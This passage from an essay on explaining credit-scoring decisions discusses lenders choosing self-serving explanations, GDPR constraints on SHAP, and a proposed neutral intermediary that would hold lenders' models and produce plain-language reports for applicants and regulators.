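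Some explanations are more defensible than others. A regulator could reject tools that did little better than random selection in FinRegLab's tests. But even the better tools often identified different inputs, so a company could still choose among their explanations.

Anyone who can run the model can check a what-if statement, which limits how far a company can mislead. But an applicant usually can't run it, and an authority that can has less need of the company's explanation because it can test the model directly. Bordt and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms often serve the law's aims better. This seems right for discrimination, where the evidence is in how the model treats many people. But a single applicant who wants to know whether to correct a balance or pay off a card still needs an explanation of their own case.

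### A neutral body to explain scores

Bauer and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They note that lenders have reasons to prefer explanations that protect their reputation or attract less attention from regulators. They also doubt that courts can solve the problem, because judges usually lack the technical knowledge to decide whether an explanation is good enough, and procedures differ between countries. In Austria, the data protection authority can examine trade secrets confidentially. In Germany, according to the white paper, people have to go to the civil courts, which can protect secrets from outsiders but not from the opposing party.

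One proposal is for an intermediary to store lenders' models, training data and documentation. Applicants could ask the intermediary for a plain-language report combining attributions with counterfactuals, and regulators could ask for a report on the whole model, but neither group would see the model itself.

A public agency would be independent and could compel lenders to cooperate, but might be slow and short of expertise. A private company paid by lenders would have a conflict of interest. If the company handled personal data only on a lender's behalf, data protection law would require it to follow the lender's instructions, which is hard to reconcile with independence. If its report differed from the lender's own explanation, the applicant could use the discrepancy to claim damages.

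Data protection law could influence which explanation method people use. Bauer and colleagues warn that SHAP needs records of other people, and that the GDPR restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes. Marginal and conditional replacement both draw on past borrowers' records, whereas changing one field in the applicant's own record or comparing it with an invented reference record does not. A lender might therefore choose a replacement method because it is legally safer, even if another method is more faithful. The white paper suggests that the Bayreuth judgment implicitly accepts such reuse, but the court did not discuss the issue.

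The intermediary would take the choice of explanation away from the party that benefits from that choice. The intermediary would still have to decide which inputs to group, what to replace them with and whom to compare the applicant with. Bauer and colleagues want its reports to warn people that they are second-hand accounts of a black box. That warning is sensible for methods that approximate the model. But an intermediary that holds the model could run it with a lower balance, with lower utilisation and with both, and report the exact scores.

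They suggest testing the idea in pilot programmes and judging the pilots by how quickly reports arrive, how many disputes they resolve, how many violations they uncover and how satisfied users are. An intermediary could do well on most of these measures with clear, prompt reports that named the wrong inputs, so a pilot would also need to check the reports against the models.
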